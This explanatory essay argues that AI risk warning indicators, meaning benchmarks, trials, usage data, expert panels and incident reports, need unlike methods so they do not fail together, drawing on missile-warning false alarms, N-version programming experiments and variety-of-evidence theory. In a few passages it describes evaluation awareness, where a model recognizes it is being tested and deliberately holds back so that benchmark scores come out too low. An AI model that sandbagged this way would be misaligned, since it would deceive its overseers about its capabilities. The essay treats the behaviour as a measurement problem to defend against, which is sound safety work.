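# Using unlike measurement methods so that AI warning indicators do not fail together

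## Warning indicators and why several can be wrong at once

A warning indicator is a quantity that people watch because a change in it should prompt a decision about AI risk. Examples include a new model's score on a test of laboratory biology and a count of frauds in which the criminals used a chatbot. Any single indicator may be wrong, so people who watch for dangerous developments like to have several, but this helps only to the extent that the indicators don't go wrong at the same time. Engineers who build safety-critical systems face the same problem, and one of their answers is design diversity, which is doing one job by different methods so that one flaw cannot make them all fail.

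The main users of such indicators are the companies that build the most capable models and the governments that regulate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes how developers have published safety frameworks that tie actions, such as pausing deployment or tightening information security, to levels of capability. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish the assessments. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Most of the thresholds are still described in words, with no number at which anyone must act. A typical one is "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon, where uplift means how much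 better people do a task with an AI system than without it.

A warning indicator can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose a company tests whether its new model would help someone make a pathogen. If the test misses this ability, the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards, and people who mean harm can use it until something else reveals the danger. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't take them back even then. If the test gives a false alarm, the company holds back a harmless product, perhaps for months, and loses revenue to competitors, and people are more sceptical of its next alarm.

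Five measurement methods produce most of the indicators in use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a developer or an outside laboratory runs on a model. A randomized trial randomly assigns people to do a task with or without an AI system, and the difference between the groups measures uplift. Usage and economic data record what people do with systems already on the market and the effects on output and jobs. Expert judgement is an estimate from people who know the field. Jackson and colleagues note that keeping cognitive biases in check usually takes a structured setting and an experienced facilitator. An incident report records a harm or near miss after the event, often from press coverage. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes a BBC article about a Soviet missile-warning computer that raised a false alarm in 1983.

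Jackson and colleagues would like risk analysts to combine experimental, historical and expert data, but they say that how to select and aggregate these data is an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that a second source may add much less than it seems to.

### Failing separately and failing together

Suppose two indicators each miss 30 out of 100 real dangers. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by the first gives no clue to whether the second will also miss, the second will miss 30% of the 30 that the first missed, which is 9. Somebody who acts on either signal then catches the other 91. If the two always fail together, they miss the same 30 dangers, and the watcher catches 70, the same as with one indicator. In that case, the second indicator probably makes the watcher more confident without improving detection.

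In a common-cause failure, several indicators are wrong together because of one shared flaw. The flaw is often a shared assumption, a condition that must hold for each indicator to be right. For example, two hacking benchmarks might come from different organizations and use different tasks and scoring, but both need the model to try its best. If the model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and holds back, both scores will be too low, however carefully each organization designed its tasks.

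The link between indicators can be harder to spot than that. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate on. That data includes test results and past incidents. If a panel of experts reads the two low benchmark scores and then gives a reassuring forecast, three indicators agree because of one fact about the model.

Real pairs of indicators mostly fall between 9% and 30%. Where a pair falls can't be worked out from the two separate miss rates alone, because it depends on whether the same cases are hard for both indicators, a relationship that reliability theorists have put into formulas. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues count the pairs among a risk model's parameters, where five parameters make ten pairs and ten make forty-five, and the same count applies to indicators. They say that most current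 risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

Redundancy means having more than one indicator for the same thing, whether or not the indicators are alike. Design diversity is redundancy that uses different methods, chosen so that one flaw does not make them all fail. A second thermometer of the same make protects against one of them breaking, but not against the factory misprinting the scale on the whole batch. A thermometer from another maker that works on a different principle probably protects against the misprint.

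### Two physical effects in missile warning

The American system for detecting a missile attack contains both kinds of protection. Much of it is secret, but Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces. (A newer instruction may have replaced it.) Some of the protection he describes is redundancy. The system sends the same event data over several communication paths at once, so that one broken link does not stop a message, and software deletes the duplicates. Two fixed ground sites can process the satellite data in parallel, but a fault in the satellites would affect both. Hayes makes a similar point about two warning networks, one for attacks on North America and one for regional commanders abroad.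 They share satellites and ground stations, so one fault could affect both.

Missile warning gets its design diversity from what the military calls dual phenomenology, the use of two different physical effects. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's hot exhaust, while ground radars send out radio waves and pick up the echo from the missile itself. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the United States issues an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected a potential threat, so a detection from space needs a match from ground radar or aircraft. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, says the purpose is to mitigate false alarms.

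Combining radar with infrared sensors works because different things fool them. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, an American radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile in 1960. The moon reflects radio waves but has no exhaust plume for an infrared sensor to detect. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a plume to an infrared sensor but produces no radar echo.

Using different kinds of sensors does not prevent false alarms that arise in the systems that process and display their data. The United States has had two such alarms. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how, on 9 November 1979, somebody loaded a realistic training tape into the computer that ran the early-warning programs. Screens at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at an alternate command post in Maryland all showed a massive Soviet strike because they were displaying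 the same tape. In June 1980, a single failed computer chip made the displays show two attacking missiles, then none, then 200, and the figures at different posts did not always match. Many officers took this alarm less seriously than the first.

Both times, the officers cleared the alarm by checking the raw data from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. They could do this because they had a way to get that data without going through the faulty machinery. If they had been able to see only the processed displays, having different kinds of sensors would have helped little.

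### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had ground radars around its borders, and in the early 1980s it added satellites to give leaders more time to decide, perhaps 30 minutes instead of the 15 that radar might allow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Nine satellites took turns watching the American missile fields from highly elliptical orbits. The designers chose a grazing view, along the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight that clouds reflect.

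Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, one of these satellites was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and in line with the sun and the missile fields in Montana. Forden and colleagues, reconstructing the event, think that high clouds over the missile fields reflected far more sunlight into the detectors than the designers had allowed for. In a bunker south of Moscow, the computers reported one launch, then another, and eventually five. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, but all of them used data from the satellite, so a flaw in that data could get through every one.

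Petrov judged the alarm false and, by his own account, telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. His main reason, which did not depend on the sensors, was that he had learned an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted such a new system and found it suspicious that the alarm had passed so many checks so cleanly. Thirty years later he put his odds of having been right at 50-50.

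Russia Matters lists the radars' lack of any evidence of an attack among Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, and *Physics Today* likewise notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But *Physics Today* also says that the radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Forden and colleagues put an intercontinental missile's flight at 25 to 30 minutes and the radar's warning at 15 at most, so for the first ten minutes or more the radars would have detected nothing whether or not an attack was under way. Forden estimates that the whole alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes. If so, the radars' silence gave Petrov almost no information when he made his decision. It became informative later, and he says that he felt sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

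The BBC's account also mentions a group of operators who told Petrov that they had registered no missiles. The article calls them "satellite radar operators", which leaves it unclear what instrument they were using. The Soviet system therefore had something like a second opinion, but the operators counted only as a support service, and the protocol required a decision based on the computer readouts.

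Sources disagree about how close the alarm came to starting a war. The BBC says that Soviet protocol called for retaliation. Chatham House, the London institute, describes a lesser next step, a preliminary command that would have readied the chain of command for a launch order. Forden worries instead that the glint looked like five missiles only by chance. If it had looked like hundreds, the argument that calmed Petrov would have suggested a real attack.

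Afterwards the Soviet Union apparently also kept a satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, so that at least one of the two viewing angles would always be free of reflections. This design diversity addressed one known flaw, but both satellites still detected infrared light, so a fault in how the system recognized a plume could have caused errors in both.

The opposite mistake came in January 1995, when Russian radars took a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin activated the case that linked him to his military advisers. Western analysts believe that Russian satellites, which had the American missile fields in view, showed that no land-based missile had been launched. The satellites were only a partial check on the radars because they could not watch the oceans, and so could not rule out further launches from submarines. As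 with the radars in 1983, the lack of a detection is evidence against an attack only if the sensor could have detected that attack.

### Which error the missile rule prevents

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree is a both-rule, which raises the alarm only when all the indicators signal, whereas an either-rule raises it when any one does. Strategic Command requires confirmation where a mistake could start a nuclear war, but does something close to the reverse for regional missile attacks. Short-range missiles arrive quickly, and the response to a warning is mostly for troops to protect themselves. The instruction that Hayes analyses therefore puts speed ahead of certainty for these attacks and accepts more false reports. It also states that no setting of the system eliminates false reports, and that operators can reduce them only by giving up some ability to detect attacks.

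Much AI monitoring is more like the regional case. Its users mostly fear misses, such as a model crossing a dangerous threshold without triggering any indicator, and several of the weaknesses that the workshop participants raised, including under-reporting and evaluation awareness, make misses more likely. The missile rule would therefore suit these users poorly. In the earlier example, two indicators each miss 30% of dangers and fail independently. If either signal is enough to raise the alarm, 9 dangers in 100 are missed. If both signals are required, the alarm catches only 49 (0.7 × 0.7) and misses 51. If the same two indicators always failed together, requiring both would miss only 30.

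## Do independently built systems fail independently? Theory and experiment from software engineering

The figures of 9 and 51 misses in that example hold only if the two indicators fail independently. Software engineers have tested whether separately built systems do, because N-version programming, a method some of them proposed in the late 1970s for making programs reliable, depends on it. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting one another. The system runs every version on the same input and uses the most common answer. With three versions, the system still answers correctly if only one is wrong. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two of the three will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

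That gain looked large enough that some engineers hoped to save on testing. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order. Pairs of separately written programs were already controlling the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written versions would fail independently, because people who work alone on the same hard problem tend to make the same mistakes, so they designed an experiment to test this.

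### The launch-interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email so that nobody picked up a hint in conversation.

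Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests. They estimate that a million unusual radar events correspond to about twenty years of operation.

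Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that recalculates the result. Knight and Leveson calculated the gap as 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

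The mistakes behind the shared failures were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, accounted for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

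About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all appeared in programs from both universities, which are some 3,000 miles apart, so copying is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

### What the critics said

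Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first publishing the result.

One criticism of the experiment was that it was classroom programming, with no common standards and only 200 tests, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson reply that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. The programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, a lower rate than any published for the UCLA experiments. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind shared failures. Testers probably overlook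 the same cases as programmers.

The critics also had a competing result from a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, where only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance. But different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, which is the risk for a voting system, and the UCLA team had not tested for this. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ than the six-page specification given to Knight and Leveson's students.

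A third objection was about what counts as a failure. If three programs give three different wrong answers, the voter can detect that something is wrong, so the critics did not want to count this as a system failure. Knight and Leveson answer that by this definition, one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. I think both sides have a point, because whether this should count as a failure depends on whether the system has something safe to do when it gets no answer.

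The best reply to the critics was a repeat experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected 20 programs from four universities, using a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The criticism that all these experiments used students and fairly small programs still stands. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations that assume independence may overstate the benefit of N-version programming, not that it fails to help.

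### How much a second or third version helps

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compares nine such experiments and finds similar faults in most of them, often because the specification was incomplete or ambiguous. In an experiment with reactor-shutdown software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the coding mistakes, which tend to be made by only one team, but only two of the specification faults, which several teams are likely to share.

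Bishop also suggests why the launch-interceptor problem may have been unusually prone to shared failures. Each program combines many of its conditions with a logical "or", which is true if any of them is true. If a program wrongly computes one condition as false, the mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false. A completely different mistake in another program is hidden and exposed by the same inputs, so the two programs fail together although they have no mistake in common. Bishop thinks the problem could be something of a worst case for this effect. But the NASA programs had little scope for it, and shared failures still limited the gains from voting there.

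Voting among separately written programs reduced failures in these experiments, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used Knight and Leveson's data to compare single programs with every possible group of three. The average program failed on about 698 inputs in a million and the average triple on about 37, a reduction by a factor of 19. If failures had been independent, the published failure counts imply that the average triple would have failed on about 1 in a million. In the NASA data, the factor ranged from 2 to 64, depending on which sensor failures the experimenters simulated, and it was mostly smaller where the individual programs were more reliable. In Knight and Leveson's data, however, the factor rose when Littlewood and colleagues removed the less reliable programs.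 They conclude that it is very difficult, if possible at all, to predict whether voting will help more or less as the individual programs become more reliable.

Language models have since made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and two groups repeated this kind of experiment in 2026. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave the original launch-interceptor specification to five coding agents (systems that let a language model write, run and correct code), using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million inputs. Still, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

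Most of these shared failures come from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle contains them. Changing the programming language did not prevent the mistake. If the programs in each language had failed independently, there would have been about 3 shared failures among the Pascal programs, 5 among the Rust programs and 24 among the Python programs, but each language had 419.

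Voting helped here too. The average program failed 387 times, the average triple failed 131 times, and 68% of the triples never failed. Nearly all the other triples seem to have failed exactly 419 times, as expected if 18 of the 48 programs shared the circle mistake. A triple with at most one of those 18 programs was nearly perfect, but a triple with two of them did no better than either of the two alone.

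Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked a broader question with 12 models, 224 programming-contest problems and five languages. Within a problem, about 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would produce. Their design also let them compare different ways of making the programs unlike. They calculated how much a vote of three would gain if failures were independent, and then what share of that gain it really achieved:

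| How the three programs were chosen | Alike | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote them | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Varying the prompt to the same model produces programs that look a bit different but fail in much the same places. Varying the model helps more, and the pair of models with the least correlated failures reached 59%. Even the most reliable pair was slightly less reliable than the best single model (0.97 against 0.98), so mixing models does not make up for adding weak ones. Nogueira and colleagues did not include the largest models of the time, and contest problems are a narrow sample of programming.

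They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the 34 had the same underlying fault, a rule of thumb based on the size of a grid that ignored how the values were arranged in it. Similarly, two AI benchmarks could disagree about individual models and still rest on the same assumptions.

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

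Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained the effect before the experiment appeared in its final form. They considered the population of all programs that competent teams might write for a specification. The difficulty of an input $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is the fraction of those programs that fail on $x$. Two teams working in complete isolation amount to two random draws from that population, so the chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)\times\theta(x)$.

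To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over the inputs that the system will meet, which gives $E[\theta^2]$. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the average failure rate squared, which is how often two such programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance can't be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult.

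The extra term can be much larger than the first. Suppose that programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If every input has a difficulty of 1%, two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000. If 1 input in 50 has a difficulty of 50% and the rest have a difficulty of zero, the average is still 1%, but two programs fail together on 1 input in 200. Adding the second program then only halves the number of failures, whereas it would cut them a hundredfold if the programs failed independently.

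This argument holds even if the teams never talk to each other or share a textbook. Isolating the teams guarantees that they work independently, but not that their systems fail independently. For warning indicators, the inputs are dangerous developments, and $\theta(x)$ is the chance that an indicator of a certain kind misses development $x$. Ten organizations may design ten benchmarks without ever meeting, but a danger that takes months of use to appear is difficult for all ten to detect.

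### How unlike methods can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from one population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If two versions come from two different methods, A and B, each input has two difficulties, $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$. The chance that both versions fail on $x$ is the product of the two, and averaging over inputs gives

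$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent versions would. If A and B are the same method, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which cannot be negative.

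Negative dependence does occur in real programs, as Bishop reports from a follow-up to a reactor-protection project with teams in England, Norway and Finland. The experimenters could switch individual faults on and off and count how often each pair failed together. Some pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and others far less. The pairs that fell furthest below the prediction were faults in similar functions with a yes-or-no output. The fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1 and the fault in the other only a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong at the same time.

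Because $(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2$ is never negative, $E[\theta_A\theta_B]$ is at most the average of $E[\theta_A^2]$ and $E[\theta_B^2]$. This means the probability that a mixed pair fails together is at most the average of the probabilities for two As and for two Bs. Someone who doesn't know which method is better therefore does at least as well by using one of each as by choosing one at random and using it twice. If A is much better than B, two As may still beat the mixed pair.

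The models have limits when applied to AI monitoring. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that most of them make very restrictive assumptions and fit versions developed in rigorous isolation. An expert panel that has read the benchmark results is not isolated from the benchmarks. The difficulties are also hard to measure. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs and a million inputs with known right answers, while the people who monitor AI have a handful of indicators and, so far, few confirmed dangers to check them against. They can use the covariance mainly as a reason to ask whether the dangers one indicator tends to miss are the same ones the other tends to miss, which they can try to answer by reasoning. The same question arises for two-legged safety arguments, which back one claim with two separate bodies of evidence.

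### An example with AI indicators

Suppose half of all dangerous developments show up in short tests and the other half only in long use. The first kind might include an ability to write working attack code, and the second a tendency to make users dependent over several months. Benchmark A misses 5% of the short-test dangers and 55% of the long-use dangers, so it misses 30% overall.

If a second benchmark has the same profile, and the two miss cases independently within each kind of danger, then both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the short-test dangers and 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the long-use dangers, for an average of 15.25%. Independence across all dangers would have given 9%, as before. The difference of 6.25 points is the variance term, since each difficulty is 25 points from the mean and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Nearly all the shared misses are long-use dangers.

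Suppose we replace the second benchmark with a usage indicator that has the reverse profile, missing 55% of the short-test dangers and 5% of the long-use dangers. It also misses 30% overall, so on its own it is as good as the benchmark. But the share of dangers that both indicators miss is now 0.05 × 0.55 = 2.75% for each kind, and so 2.75% overall. The covariance is minus 6.25 points.

The equal split between the two kinds of danger is a guess, and nobody knows the real one. The split doesn't affect the unlike pair's result, because that pair misses 2.75% of either kind. The two benchmarks could miss anywhere from 0.25% of dangers, if every danger shows up in short tests, to 30.25%, if none does. They miss fewer than the unlike pair only if fewer than about 1 danger in 12 is of the long-use kind.

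The assumption that the indicators fail independently within each kind of danger matters more. Suppose some further flaw links the two indicators as tightly as possible, so that within each kind, the weaker one misses every danger that the better one misses. The unlike pair then misses 5% of dangers, and the two benchmarks miss 30%, the same as one benchmark alone.

### The alarm rule decides which error unlike methods reduce

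These percentages are all for the either-rule. Under the both-rule, a danger gets through if either indicator misses it, so the share that gets through is 30% plus 30%, minus the share both miss, which would otherwise be counted twice.

| Pair of indicators | Missed under the either-rule | Missed under the both-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks with the same profile | 15.25% | 44.75% |
| Two independent indicators | 9% | 51% |
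| Benchmark and usage indicator | 2.75% | 57.25% |

The order reverses under the both-rule, because the alarm stays silent if either indicator misses a danger. When two benchmarks miss the same dangers, the pair misses fewer in total. The benchmark and the usage indicator miss different dangers, so together they miss more than half. Under this rule, any pair misses at least as much as a single indicator, which would have missed 30%.

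For false alarms, the two columns are reversed. Suppose two kinds of harmless development are equally common. In one, a model has memorized the answers to public tests, which raises its benchmark scores. In the other, a burst of publicity raises usage. If a benchmark gives a false alarm in 55% of cases of the first kind and 5% of the second, and a usage indicator does the reverse, then requiring both signals gives false alarms in 2.75% of cases for the unlike pair and 15.25% for two benchmarks. If either signal is enough, the unlike pair gives false alarms in 57.25% of cases and the two benchmarks in 44.75%.

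Using unlike indicators therefore reduces the error that occurs only when both are wrong, which is a miss under the either-rule and a false alarm under the both-rule. It also makes the other error more common.

Using unlike indicators adds few false alarms under the either-rule when false alarms are rare to begin with. With false-alarm rates of 1% and 11% in place of 5% and 55%, the either-rule gives false alarms in 11.39% of harmless cases for two alike indicators and 11.89% for two unlike ones. That increase of half a percentage point is worth accepting if the same unlikeness cuts misses from 15.25% to 2.75%. An even better pair for the either-rule would miss different dangers but give false alarms on the same harmless events. This is possible because the dangers that an indicator misses and the harmless events that trigger it are different sets of cases.

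The Gothenburg railway in effect used an either-rule. According to Knight and Leveson, the signals went to red if the two programs disagreed, so a red output from either program was enough to stop a train. This works because a stopped train is safe. Bishop calculates that if each program has a 90% chance of containing no faults, and any two faulty programs are assumed to fail together, a pair that stops on disagreement is safe 99% of the time, while three programs with a majority vote are right 97% of the time. But the pair also causes needless stops. In 18% of pairs exactly one program is faulty, and the trains stop every time it wrongly outputs red, whereas a vote of three would have overruled it.

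## When a second, unlike source adds little to the evidence

The formulas for joint failure give the chance that two indicators will both be wrong, but a watcher usually has to decide how far to believe indicators that already agree. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, a general rule in the philosophy of science, more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly, other things equal. Alarms may be the evidence that a model is dangerous, or quiet indicators the evidence that it is safe. Claveau and Grenier point out in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that physicists, economists and nursing scientists all praise combining answers from different sources. But the thesis has exceptions, and some of them bear on AI monitoring.

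### When repeating one source beats adding another

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) gives the best-known counterexample. In its model, a hypothesis has a testable consequence, and a source reports whether that consequence holds. The watcher doesn't know whether the source is reliable. A reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whatever the facts are.

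In one numerical example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Its consequence has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one source raise the probability to 80%, while one positive report from each of two sources raises it only to 77%.

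Two positive reports from a single source can raise the watcher's trust in it from 20% to 76%. Suppose the source is reliable in 2,000 of 10,000 cases. The consequence holds in half of those 2,000, so 1,000 cases produce two positive reports. In the other 8,000, the source reports at random with a 20% chance of a positive each time, so both reports are positive in 4% of them, or 320 cases. The source is therefore reliable in 1,000 of the 1,320 cases with two positive reports, or 76%.

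With two separate sources, both are reliable in 400 of the 10,000 cases, and 200 of these produce two positive reports. Exactly one is reliable in 3,200 cases. The consequence holds in half of these, and the unreliable source happens to agree in a fifth of that half, which adds 320 cases with two positive reports. Neither is reliable in 6,400 cases, and 256 of these produce two positive reports by luck. At least one source is therefore reliable in 520 of the 776 cases with two positive reports, or 67%, compared with 76% when a single source gives both reports. A positive report from a reliable source guarantees that the consequence holds, so the two reports are stronger evidence when they come from the single source.

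Repeating the measurement is in effect a test of the source, because a source that reports at random would probably have given mixed results. If $r$ is the chance that a source is reliable and $a$ the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report, two separate sources are better exactly when

$$(1-a)(1-r) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so one source gives stronger evidence than two. If the watcher thinks a source is more likely to be reliable than not, two sources always give stronger evidence.

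### Sources with a fixed bias

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) argues that unreliable sources in science rarely give random results. If an economist computes a correlation twice from the same data, the second answer will match the first, even if the data are misleading. Claveau also gives the example of the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected an unknown systematic error, which another run with the same equipment would have reproduced. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam of neutrinos from CERN but a different detector. ICARUS could therefore expose a defect in OPERA's detector, which became the official explanation, but not a fault in the beam.

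Claveau keeps most of the model and changes how an unreliable source behaves. It now has a fixed bias, either towards positive reports or towards negative ones, and $a$ becomes the watcher's probability that the bias is positive. A second report from the same source must then agree with the first, so it adds nothing. The change makes no difference to two fully separate sources. With Bovens and Hartmann's numbers, the probability of the hypothesis after two positive reports is:

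| How an unreliable source behaves | One source, two reports | Two separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at random | 80% | 77% |
| Has a fixed bias | 65% | 77% |

With fixed biases, two fully separate sources are always better evidence than one. But real sources are often only partly separate, and when Claveau allows for degrees of independence, some exceptions return. These exceptions make up about 2% of the combinations of values the model allows, and all of them involve sources the watcher gives less than an 18% chance of being reliable. If the watcher is nearly sure that two partly linked sources are biased towards raising alarms, two alarms mostly confirm that they share that bias, and the watcher may believe in the danger less after the second alarm than after the first.

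Claveau suggested that the thesis might hold as long as the sources are reasonably trustworthy, but Claveau and Grenier later showed that it can fail even then. They distinguish variety in the sources, which can have separate reasons for being unreliable, from variety in the reports, which can be about different consequences of the hypothesis. In one of their examples, the source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 33% chance of a positive bias. Each consequence appears in 33% of cases if the hypothesis is true and in 1% if it is false.

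A positive report on one consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. If the same source then gives a positive report on a different consequence, the probability drops to 67%. This is because both consequences appear together in only about 11% of cases (0.33 × 0.33) even if the hypothesis is true, whereas a source with a positive bias reports both every time. The probability of such a bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

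An AI developer could meet this situation if one testing firm reported two different signs of danger in a model, each rare even in dangerous models. Asking the same source a new question does not replace asking a separate source. In the example, getting the second report from a source with its own separate reasons for error would have raised the probability of the hypothesis to 93%, by Claveau and Grenier's formula.

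In Claveau and Grenier's model, moving from one shared source to fully separate ones always strengthens the evidence, but moving only part of the way sometimes weakens it. If the reports are about independent consequences, this happens in at least 12% of the combinations of values they examined. Making the consequences more varied weakens the evidence in about 28%. These percentages are shares of a grid of combinations and don't measure how often such situations arise in practice. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis that more varied evidence is stronger is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

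### Which kind of unreliability AI indicators have

Osimani and Landes (2023) argue in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* that both earlier models go too far in assuming that an unreliable source carries no information. In their own model, reliable sources make random errors, and biased sources favor one answer but do not always give it.

Suppose a source is either reliable, and right 90% of the time, or biased, and gives a positive report 98% of the time whatever the facts. If the hypothesis is true, one positive report hardly helps us tell which it is. But a reliable source would give twenty positive reports in a row only 12% of the time, and a biased one 67% of the time, so an unbroken run is evidence of bias. Petrov reasoned in a similar way in 1983, when he found it suspicious that the alarm had passed so many checks so cleanly.

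AI indicators are probably closer to Osimani and Landes's sources than to the others. This is a judgement, since these models come from the philosophy of science and their designers did not test them on AI. Running a benchmark twice on one AI model gives slightly different scores because its answers vary. But memorized answers raise the score on every run, and evaluation awareness can lower it on every run, so repetition does not expose the flaw, as in Claveau's model. The flaw also shifts the score without fully determining it, as in Osimani and Landes's model, since an AI model that holds back a little may still score above the danger threshold.

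Bovens and Hartmann's counterexample is therefore a poor reason to rerun the same benchmark instead of looking for another method. It applies better to a trial with very few participants, where chance can outweigh the effect and a repeat would probably reveal this. Claveau also sets aside sources that are merely miscalibrated. If a watcher knows that a benchmark reads ten points too high, they can subtract ten points and still use it.

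### Two-legged safety arguments

Engineers who justify safety-critical software have met the same problem in practice. Some standards recommend a multi-legged argument. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) reports that the safety case for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used two legs.

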